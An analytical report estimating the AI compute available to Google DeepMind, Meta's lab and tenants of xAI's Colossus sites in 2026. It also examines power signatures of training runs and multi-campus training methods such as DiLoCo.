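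Rented capacity could soon matter much more. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, $7.5 billion a year pays for about 640,000 H100e. For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of Meta's rented chips to the lab. This assumption has little effect at 90,000 H100e but would have a large one at 640,000.

Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025 used a small share of the chips it owned. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, on 32,000 H100s. That is equal to 4% of the 829,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2024, 6% of the 562,000 it had in operation and 13% of the 248,000 it used for frontier AI. It is also equal to about a third of the 100,000 H100s in a cluster that Meta had said it would use to train frontier models.

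### What executives said in 2026

Both companies talked about scarce capacity throughout 2026. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, Ashkenazi said just over half of Google's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud in 2026, almost the same share as in 2025. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, expected supply to stay short all year.

Pichai said in April, in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), that Google chooses between internal and external projects by planning first for what DeepMind needs to train frontier models. Cloud's revenue would have been higher with more capacity. Pichai repeated the point in an October interview, described in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He called the policy "forgoing short-term revenues" but gave no figure for the revenue or the chips involved.

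DeepMind has first claim on the chips, but it could get everything it asks for and still use only a quarter of the fleet. The policy suggests that its research is better protected from surges in customer demand than OpenAI's was in March 2025. Google can also reassign chips easily. In a March conference transcript (Alphabet, 2026), Ashkenazi said that Google mostly uses TPUs internally and shifts that capacity to where it is needed.

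Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google could still have given priority to research during this growth. If its fleet grew 2.6-fold, like the world's, and Cloud's share stayed at about half, the other half also grew 2.6-fold. The Gemini app, which had reached 1 billion users, is a bigger concern for training because its inference uses the same half of the fleet as DeepMind's research.

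Google's purchases are also becoming a worse guide to the capacity it can use. In July, Ashkenazi said that Google would rent more capacity from other companies while it built its own (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which makes its available capacity larger than its own fleet. Google has also begun agreeing to put TPUs in customers' own data centers, with most of the revenue due in 2027, so its fleet is smaller than the number of TPUs produced would suggest.

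Meta has said less about who gets priority for its compute. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on the company's July earnings call that it would be "foolish" to sell all of its compute for a short-term profit, and that he expected much higher margins from selling AI services. That suggests Meta will keep much of its capacity, but not necessarily for training. Zuckerberg's plans include better advertising, business agents and a personal assistant, all of which need inference.

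The assistant, Muse, is already adding to that demand. Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in about six weeks. According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), Zuckerberg wants to make Muse ten times as compute-efficient within a year, but it will still use more compute in total if usage grows more than tenfold. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in a year, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). More chips are coming, but the lab's share is no easier to estimate than it was in 2025.

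### Which assumptions matter most

The table takes Epoch AI's median case and changes one input at a time to the ends of its 90% range.

| Lab | Input | Range of the input | Resulting estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chips Google owned | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | 1.34–1.85 |
| Google DeepMind | Share of chips in operation | 55–88% | 1.26–2.02 |
| Google DeepMind | Cloud's share of compute | 45–55% | 1.54–1.61 |
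| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 20–61% | 1.32–2.02 |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's share of the other half | 40–81% | 1.28–1.98 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chips Meta owned | 1.87–2.84 million H100e | 0.82–1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Share of chips in operation | 62–91% | 0.84–1.18 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Lab's share of Meta's operating fleet | 33–81% | 0.66–1.48 |
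| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Rented capacity | 0–279,000 H100e | 0.89–1.17 |

Meta's estimate clearly depends most on the lab's share of the fleet. For Google, the installation lag affects the estimate as much as either of the two guesses about DeepMind's share. The guesses matter more when combined, because they put DeepMind's share of the whole fleet anywhere from 32% to 67%, or 1.09 to 2.29 million H100e. Cloud's share, which Google has put at about half, is the only input the company has disclosed, and it hardly affects the result.

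The growth in each lab's capacity is harder to estimate than its size. Epoch AI's medians imply that both labs' capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, from 420,000 H100e at DeepMind and 248,000 at Meta's lab. Most of that estimated increase reflects growth in the parent companies' fleets, because Epoch AI had even less evidence about how the companies divided their chips in 2024 and assumed that the labs' shares were 44% and 45%. If Meta moved a large part of its fleet to frontier AI in late 2025, its lab's capacity grew much faster than the medians imply.

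Disclosing the share of each company's fleet that its AI lab uses would narrow the estimates considerably. If Google confirmed that DeepMind uses 46% of its operating fleet, DeepMind's range would shrink to about 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e, and a figure for installed power like OpenAI's would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. If Meta confirmed 52% for its lab, that lab's range would be roughly 0.8 to 1.3 million. Knowing how much of each lab's capacity goes to research would be even more useful for forecasting training.

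## Colossus: a training site rented to competitors

Colossus is a pair of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built to train its Grok models. In 2026 xAI's new parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent much of its computing capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. The leases changed who could use the chips, and perhaps whether they were used to train models or to serve customers, but looking at the buildings would not have revealed this.

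### How the tenants arrived

Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. xAI got its first cluster running in 122 days inside an existing factory, and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX compares these times with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. In the first version of its prospectus, SpaceX reported a "nameplate compute draw" of 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 a year later and 1.0 in March 2026. The draw had reached 1.4 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

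SpaceX says it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". But the gigawatt was the total for both sites, and Colossus 1 accounted for about 0.3 gigawatts. By June, SpaceX had agreed to rent out a large part of that capacity.

Four companies now have a claim on the chips:

| User | Chips | Payment | Period | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | The remainder | Owner | Since 2024 | Training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and serving Grok |
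| Anthropic | About 325,000 GPUs across both sites | $1.25 billion a month | May 2026 to May 2029 | Inference |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | Business demand for Gemini |
| Cursor | Undisclosed | Staff, data and know-how | From April 2026 | Developing and training models |

SpaceX's filing contains the terms for Anthropic and for Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX later agreed to buy. The Next Web took Google's terms from another SpaceX filing.

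After the first three months, Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. A training run takes about that long, so a forecaster can be fairly sure who will have these chips for the next run but not for the one after it.

At full price, the two leases would bring SpaceX about $74 billion by mid-2029, but SiliconANGLE reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The cancellation rights probably also explain this gap.

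The leases are already a large business. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Three months of Anthropic's lease at full price would be $3.75 billion, about half of that revenue. This would be 38% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, and could account for most of the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute that Anthropic blamed for its lower margin.

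### What the tenants pay per chip

Anthropic's price works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google's to $11.46. The difference may be mostly due to the chips each company gets. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to the website Live in the Future, and Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 300,000 H100e. If Anthropic has all of them, its other 105,000 or so GPUs are at Colossus 2. Assuming those are as powerful as GB200s, they add about 266,000 H100e, for a total of 566,000. If Google's chips are also as powerful as GB200s, Google gets about 278,000 H100e.

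Anthropic would then be paying about $3.00 per H100e-hour and Google about $4.50, compared with the $1.70 implied by OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would imply about a million H100e at Colossus, nearly twice the likely number.

### Moving 300,000 H100e between developers

The effect on the count of developers' chips is easiest to see with the fleets of late 2025. Moving only Colossus 1 from one company to the other gives:

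| | Before (H100e) | After (H100e) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 315,000 | −49% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1,490,000 | +25% |
| Both | 1,805,000 | 1,805,000 | 0% |

Anthropic goes from 68% to 86% of OpenAI's estimated computing power, while SpaceXAI loses almost half of its computing power. The world total and the combined share of the five leading developers do not change. The actual effect on SpaceXAI was smaller because Colossus 2 had grown a good deal by the time the lease began.

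How much SpaceX kept for itself is unclear. If Colossus 2 had 1.1 gigawatts of GB200s in mid-2026, the two sites together had about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting 566,000 for Anthropic and 278,000 for Google leaves SpaceX with roughly 790,000, some of which goes to Cursor.

However, the same conversion gives too high a figure for the end of 2025. It implies that the sites' 0.8 gigawatts supported about 900,000 H100e, but Epoch AI estimates only 550,000. SpaceX's capital spending supports the lower number. Its AI business spent $18.8 billion from 2023 through 2025, which would pay for about half a gigawatt at Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX says it builds more cheaply than others, though, and the spending total may leave out leased equipment. The 0.8 gigawatts is a nameplate figure and may also include equipment that was not yet running. If the mid-2026 figure is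 too high by the same proportion, SpaceX kept only about 150,000 H100e.

The May version of SpaceX's prospectus described the Anthropic lease as a way to make money from "unused compute capacity". On June 1, SpaceX changed the phrase to "a portion of the compute capacity", although Fortune (2026) still called the capacity unused in July. The difference matters because the lease took computing power away from Grok only if xAI had been using the chips. SpaceX says in both versions that it has enough capacity for its own models and could reclaim what it rents out if needed.

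### Do the tenants train there?

Anthropic planned to use the site to serve customers. Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote in May that the Colossus compute would be used for inference. The high price fits that plan, since a company with customers waiting can earn back the cost quickly. But Brown wrote this at the start of the lease, and Anthropic could change the plan without telling anyone. SpaceX describes the equipment as "purpose-built for AI workloads", which covers training as well as inference.

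Google called its lease "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, so it too seems to have wanted the chips for inference. As SpaceX describes the tenants' agreements, only Cursor's explicitly includes training.

Even if Anthropic uses Colossus only for inference, the lease can increase the compute it has for training. At the end of 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's fleet, or 714,000 H100e, was available for research. If Anthropic had then moved 300,000 H100e of customer traffic to Colossus 1, it would have freed the same amount at its other sites, increasing its research compute by 42%. If new customers had filled Colossus 1 instead, research would have gained nothing. Anthropic signed the lease when demand was growing very quickly, so the actual gain was probably closer to zero than to 42%, though the use of one site is not enough to determine it.

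### What outsiders can observe

Physical evidence reveals much more about a site's size than about its use:

| Evidence | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling units, from which analysts estimate power | Almost nothing |
| Permits | Maximum output of generators | The applicant's name, which may not be the tenant's |
| Power contracts | Maximum grid supply and its start date | Strict limits on rapid changes in load would suggest that the parties expect large training jobs |
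| Cooling | Total heat removed, which is close to total electricity used | Little, because training and inference both produce heat |
| Network design | The largest group of chips that can work closely together | Whether a large training run is possible |
| Location | Little | Little, because remote sites can also serve customers |

Estimates of Colossus's size need care because SpaceX generates some of the electricity on site, so a contract with the local utility would not cover the whole supply. The estimates also depend on the mix of chips, since a 300-megawatt site would have about 206,000 H100e if it held only H100s and 363,000 if it held only GB200s.

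A site's network design is the best clue to what its builder intended, but it doesn't show how the site is used later. xAI presumably paid for a fast network linking every chip at Colossus 1, and Anthropic then rented the site for inference. Network cables also don't show up in satellite images. Outsiders know about the tenants from financial filings and public statements, and would know much less if SpaceX had not been preparing to sell shares.

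### Why training makes power swing

Electricity use over time is a more promising sign, because a large training run draws power in a distinctive pattern. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains the pattern. GPUs draw close to their maximum rated power while they calculate, but their draw can fall nearly to the idle level while they exchange results. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, the power draw of the whole job rises and falls with them. Pauses to save a copy of the model cause further dips.

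If each of 100,000 GPUs draws 500 watts less while exchanging results, the site's load drops by 50 megawatts and recovers a moment later. Choukse and colleagues measured a large job on H100s and found that most of the variation in power draw came in cycles lasting between a third of a second and five seconds (0.2 to 3 Hz).

Inference should look smoother. Suppose the same 100,000 GPUs form 1,000 separate groups that serve different users. Each group's load might still vary by 50 kilowatts, but at different moments, so most of the variation cancels out. The combined swing of *N* independent groups grows with the square root of *N*:

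synchronized: 1,000 × 50 kW = 50 MW

independent: √1,000 × 50 kW ≈ 1.6 MW

Total inference load still rises and falls with customer demand, but over hours.

The swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs in a run, so an observer who knew the drop per GPU could calculate from the total swing how many GPUs the run uses. Satellite images and company accounts can't supply that number.

Google Cloud has observed large power fluctuations across whole clusters, both during normal training and when jobs start or stop. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports the same pattern at the utility connection, with swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

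However, a utility would need a fast enough meter to see it. Utilities typically compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If power varies at one cycle per second, a 15-minute average hides all 900 cycles. Capturing a variation of 3 cycles per second takes more than six readings a second. Few people outside the operator and its power suppliers are likely to have such data.

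Choukse and colleagues wanted to protect the power grid, and they did not test whether an observer could identify training from a site's load. Their measurements show that training can produce a recognizable pattern when its power draw is not smoothed, but the paper gives no error rate for distinguishing training from other work.

### Why the signal is fading

The power swings can damage equipment, so operators have a strong reason to remove them. Generators, turbine shafts and long transmission lines all have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of these frequencies can amplify their oscillations. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts at a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations that stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could cause larger disturbances.

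They compare three remedies:

- Software can give the GPUs extra calculations whenever their activity drops. The engineers' version, called Firefly, could keep power at the maximum and slowed training by less than 5%, but artificial work wastes electricity.
- The GPU itself can enforce a minimum level of power. On GB200s the minimum can be as high as 90% of rated power. In a simulation based on the real training job, that setting raised energy use by 10.5%.
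- Batteries in the racks can charge while the GPUs exchange results and discharge while they calculate. This wastes little energy, but large batteries are expensive and take up space.

The engineers recommend combining batteries with one of the other methods. NVIDIA has also built in limits on how quickly a GPU's power can rise or fall, and a timer that keeps the power up for a while after work stops. The timer would make it harder to tell from power use when a job ended. *EasyRider* (2026) and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) present further research on reducing power fluctuations during training.

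Some of the signal may survive smoothing, because the GB200's power can still vary by at least 20% of its rating. It can fall to the 90% floor and briefly rise above the maximum. But an observer who didn't know the smoothing settings could no longer calculate the number of GPUs from the size of the swing. If smoothing had removed four fifths of the swing, a run on 100,000 GPUs would look like a run on 20,000.

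Chip activity at Colossus is particularly hard to infer from grid power measurements. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly Megapack batteries for its data centers, according to Electrek (2026). SpaceX says its Megapack installation was the first to reach gigawatt scale. The batteries may provide backup power or cover peaks in demand, but if they also absorb rapid changes in load, a meter on the grid side would record much steadier power use than that of the chips.

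Mixed use adds to the difficulty, because a meter for all of Colossus 2 would combine training for Grok with whatever Anthropic and Google run there. A strong, regular swing would be good evidence that someone was training, but wouldn't show who. Seeing no swing would be much weaker evidence that no one was. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a site is being used for a large run, and that smoothing would hide four out of five such runs, seeing no swing should lower the estimate only to 44%.

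### What the largest site says about training

Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and the record has since doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the record would reach 1.3 million H100e by November 2026, about what 1.1 gigawatts of GB200s provide. SpaceX is aiming for around 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2.

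With 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization, a training run confined to one campus with 1.4 million H100e could perform at most 3.8 × 10²⁷ useful operations in 90 days. That is more than seven times the estimate for Grok 4, though it doesn't mean anyone has trained such a model.

Past runs have used very different shares of the sites available to them. Llama 4 Behemoth used about a third as many chips as Meta's announced training cluster held. Grok 4 may have used most of Colossus 1. Its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 186,000 H100e for 90 days under the same assumptions, and the site had 0.3 gigawatts in early 2025, enough for about 206,000 H100s. If xAI trained in 8 bits at the same utilization, or for twice as long, it would have needed half as many chips.

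The leases further lower the limit on a single training run, because the record counts a site's total capacity, including what other developers rent. If Colossus 2 has 1.3 million H100e, and Anthropic and Google together rent 544,000 of them, SpaceX can use at most about 60% of the site for a single run. A larger building would set a new record even if SpaceX rented out all of the added capacity.

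The record may also be a poor guide to how fast training runs grow. It rises about 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Longer runs, better utilization and 8-bit arithmetic can make up some of the difference. Without them, if frontier runs started out using a third of the largest site, they would need all of the largest site of the day within about two and a half to five and a half years. After that, they could keep growing at the same rate only by using more than one site.

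## Training one model across several campuses

Microsoft has built the best-documented system for training across distant sites. Its Fairwater data centers near Atlanta and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a dedicated fiber network connects them. A training run could have about 1.2 million H100e if it can use both sites, but at most the 769,000 H100e in Atlanta if it can't.

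The table shows how the two sites have grown, based on Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Date | Atlanta (H100e) | Wisconsin (H100e) | Both (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 388,000 | 0 | 388,000 |
| April 2026 | 388,000 | 446,000 | 834,000 |
| June 2026 | 769,000 | 446,000 | 1,215,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 769,000 | 889,000 | 1,658,000 |
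| May 2028 (projected) | 769,000 | 4,528,000 | 5,297,000 |

Microsoft announced the linked system in November 2025, but the Wisconsin site didn't begin operating until five months later. Before that, the network could connect Atlanta only to Microsoft's older supercomputers.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes one network that connects every GPU within a site at 800 gigabits per second, and a separate AI WAN (wide area network) that carries data between sites. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the AI WAN. Neither announcement gives the capacity of the link between the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, which matters more for training than its length.

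Microsoft chose distant sites because no single location offered enough land and power. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job." But Microsoft lists several kinds of work for Fairwater, including pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and serving customers, so the sites could support the same job without forming one synchronized cluster. For example, one site could pre-train a model while another generated data for it.

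No named model is publicly known to have been trained across the two Fairwater sites. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably uses both, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its leading model in April 2026, at a different site, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) says the company has trained several models with a new network protocol that it uses at both Abilene and Fairwater. That protocol connects the chips within a supercomputer, so its use at both places isn't evidence that a training run spanned them.

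### Earlier runs across sites

Developers were training models across multiple sites before Fairwater, though the distances between those sites are mostly unknown. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in multiple data centers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it isn't clear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were.

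Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings. Epoch AI guesses in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that there were two to four, close together, with a total of 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 TPUs. That would be roughly 8,000 to 83,000 H100e, which many single campuses now exceed. Google may have split the training simply because its chips were in different buildings, and evidently not because the world lacked a large enough site.

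OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the main example from another company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies it as a model that one developer trained across many compute sites. The estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster relied partly on satellite images of one Microsoft site in Arizona. If OpenAI also used other sites, the run could have used more capacity than the Arizona site had.

The distances in these cases could range from a few hundred meters to hundreds of kilometers. In a May 2025 test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the distance between the Fairwater sites.

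The clearest public example from 2026 covers a larger area but uses a much smaller model. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using a method that exchanges far less data than conventional training.

### One training step at two sites

Conventional training across two sites starts with a full copy of the model at each. The developer splits every batch of training data between the sites in proportion to their computing power, so that both finish at about the same time. At Fairwater's current size, Atlanta would get 63% of each batch and Wisconsin 37%.

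The sites then exchange gradients before the next step, as the copies of a model do in any synchronized run. They weight each site's gradients by the amount of data it processed.

The size of the exchange depends on the number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients, which take up 2 terabytes (16 terabits) at 16 bits each. A link that carries 10 terabits per second needs 1.6 seconds to send them. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fiber, or 0.3% of the time needed to send the gradients.

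Whether 1.6 seconds is a long time depends on how often the sites have to exchange gradients. Suppose the developer wants to train the model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, with batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model:

time per step = 7.78 million seconds × 63 million ÷ 30 trillion ≈ 16 seconds

If the chips had to sit idle during the exchange, the run would take 10% longer. The table changes one assumption at a time.

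| Case | Exchange time | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits per second, 1,000 km, 63 million tokens per batch | 1.6 s | 10% |
| 4,000 km | 1.6 s | 10% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 s | 98% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.17 s | 1% |
| 16 million tokens per batch | 1.6 s | 39% |

Quadrupling the distance between sites has almost no effect on the length of the run, but cutting the bandwidth tenfold nearly doubles it. Smaller batches also lengthen the run, because the sites have to exchange gradients more often.

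Adding chips has a similar effect. If the developer doubled the chips at both sites but kept the same batch size, each step would take 8 seconds instead of 16. The exchange would still take 1.6 seconds, so it would add 20% to each step. A larger batch would help, but beyond the critical batch size, additional data barely improves each update and the developer wastes computation.

These percentages are worst cases, because the sites can send some gradients while they are still calculating others. Bandwidth is also fairly easy to get on a dedicated route. In Epoch AI's analysis, one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or 51 terabits per second. A single pair would cut the exchange to about 0.3 seconds, adding 2% to the length of the run. Microsoft hasn't published the capacity of its link between Atlanta and Wisconsin, but the link presumably has many pairs,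 so it is probably good enough for a trillion-parameter model.

An ordinary internet connection is a different matter. At 10 gigabits per second, the same exchange would take 27 minutes.

Distance matters little because the sites exchange data only once per training step. Developers also divide each copy of the model among many chips, which must exchange intermediate results many times within a step. Those exchanges would be much slower across 1,000 km, so developers keep them inside a site and split only the training data between sites.

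### Failures in a synchronized run

A synchronized run across two sites stops when either site does. Microsoft chose not to install backup generators or batteries for the GPUs in Atlanta because it expects the grid there to be available 99.99% of the time. That still allows about 53 minutes of outages a year, and during a joint run each outage would also idle the chips in Wisconsin.

Small faults are much more frequent. OpenAI has seen several network links drop out briefly every minute during training. Before it introduced its new protocol, losing the link between one GPU and its nearest switch made the whole job fail. The protocol sends data along hundreds of paths and can avoid a broken one within microseconds, so most of these faults no longer have a noticeable effect.

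Chip failures are harder to work around. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates runs in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate the paper calls aggressive. At that rate, a chip fails every three and a half minutes in a run with 150,000 chips, and every 26 seconds in a run with 1.2 million.

Even assuming that a run could continue on the remaining chips after a short pause to reorganize, only 88% of chip time would go to useful work with 150,000 chips, 58% with 1.2 million and 40% with 2.4 million. Doubling from 1.2 million to 2.4 million chips would therefore increase useful work by only 38%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed failure rate, but the lost time comes from the number of chips running in lockstep and would be just as great if they were all on one campus.

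### Merging the copies less often

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training) reduces the need for fast links by letting each site train on its own for a while. All sites start with the same weights. Each then takes a number of ordinary training steps on its own data, without exchanging anything, and works out how far its weights have moved. The sites average these changes:

merged change = average over all sites of (weights before the local steps − weights after them)

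A second optimizer then treats the merged change as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which Google's researchers found gives much better models than simply averaging the weights. Every site receives the new weights and starts another round.

With 24 local steps per round, the sites send a twenty-fourth as much data. In the example above, a link of 1 terabit per second would lengthen the run by 4% instead of 98%.

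The original DiLoCo still sends everything at the end of each round, so the link is idle most of the time and then overloaded. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times while training continues. If the sites merged one of 24 fragments per step, training the trillion-parameter model would take a steady 41 gigabits per second. Conventional training would need about 20 terabits per second, nearly 500 times as much, to keep the delay to 5%.

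Sites using Streaming DiLoCo still have to wait for each other. Decoupled DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, splitting them into eight groups raised the share of useful time from 58% to 88%. Each group has 150,000 chips, so the share matches that of a single synchronized group of that size.

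### How well the sparse methods work

Tests of these methods have used models far smaller than frontier models. Besides the two Google projects, the table includes *DiLoCoX* (2025), which combines DiLoCo with other ways of reducing communication, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 proposal that replaces the exact merge with an approximate one.

| Work | Largest model | Where it ran | Communication or speed | Quality |
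|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | Eight groups of chips | About 100 times less bandwidth | Matched conventional training |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Four US regions, over 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times faster than conventional training | Matched in Google's tests of the method |
| *DiLoCoX* | Over 100 billion | Clusters with slow links | 357 times faster | Negligible loss |
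| *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* | About 1 billion | Low-bandwidth settings | Much less idle time than DiLoCo | Progress close or comparable to DiLoCo's |

The speedups are large mostly because conventional training works so badly over slow links. Exchanging all the gradients of a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 96 seconds at 2 gigabits per second and 38 seconds at 5. A developer with a fast private network would see a much smaller speedup.

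The most heavily trained example that Douillard and colleagues describe in detail is a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. With eight groups and no failures, it averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training. Differences this small could easily be noise. But the run took only about 3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/16,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

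Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that quality falls as the number of separate groups or local steps increases, if total computation stays the same. A company with two to four large campuses needs few groups, so the loss from adding groups should affect it less than a project that pools thousands of small sites.

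*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) raised another doubt when it observed that earlier comparisons had focused on how well models predicted text, and that their performance on practical tasks after fine-tuning had not been studied enough. Google's 2026 work partly fills this gap with benchmark results, and reports that the method doesn't interfere with later post-training.

Decoupled DiLoCo could also let a run use chips that are free for only part of the day. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run with four permanent groups of chips and up to 12 temporary ones, which were available for half of the computation. With all 12, training took 62% as long as with the permanent groups alone, which is what perfect scaling would give. Conventional training took 80% as long with all 12, and was slower with one temporary group than with none. Decoupled DiLoCo may therefore allow a large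 run to make better use of night-time capacity that customers don't need, though this test used a model with only 2 billion parameters.

The method can also combine different chips. In a test with two generations of TPU, the system did useful work 84% of the time when every merge waited for the slowest group. Merging whenever any group was ready raised this to 100% but lowered the average score on image benchmarks from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups brought the score back up to 37.0 and kept useful time at 100%.

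### A 10-gigawatt run

Developers might also spread conventional training over many more sites than Microsoft has linked so far. In its 2025 analysis of AI's power problem, Epoch AI examined a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. About 7.4 gigawatts of that would be IT power, seven times as much as at Project Rainier, which Epoch AI lists as the largest current site by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity.

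The plan places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million GB200-generation GPUs, equivalent to 9.3 million H100s. At 30% utilization, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 100 times the estimated number used to train Grok 4.

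Epoch AI imagines using them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, it estimates that such a run could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then take 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each.

To add no more than 5% to the run, the sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second:

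- The gradients take up about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), which a link of 6 petabits per second can send in 190 milliseconds.
- The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings (about $90 billion) and server racks ($150 billion).

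The network could cost much more. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft alone had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers, though those deals may cover many other routes and uses. Even a $10 billion network would add only about 4% to the cost of the buildings and racks, so cost is unlikely to prevent a training run across several campuses.

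The batch size is a more serious uncertainty, since 1.1 billion tokens is 17 times DeepSeek's maximum. If the run could use only 63 million tokens per batch, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and the 0.21-second exchange would add almost 80% to the run. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time due to distance would still add 9%.

Epoch AI also leaves out most of the time a synchronized run of this size would lose to failures. If each GPU failed once a year, one of them would fail every 8.5 seconds. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips, only 40% of the time was useful. At that rate, 100 days of training would take 250 days, but more reliable hardware or a method like Decoupled DiLoCo could recover much of the lost time.

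Epoch AI acknowledges that distributed sites have drawbacks. The developer would need permits in many places, the extra links could fail, and saving and restarting the model would be more complicated. A future training method might also require so much communication that it works only within one campus. But utilities often struggle to supply several gigawatts in one place, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid were taking over 55 months. Epoch AI concludes that companies will build the largest single sites they can and turn to distributed training when they run out of power. It sees this option as a reason to doubt that local power shortages will slow AI scaling much.

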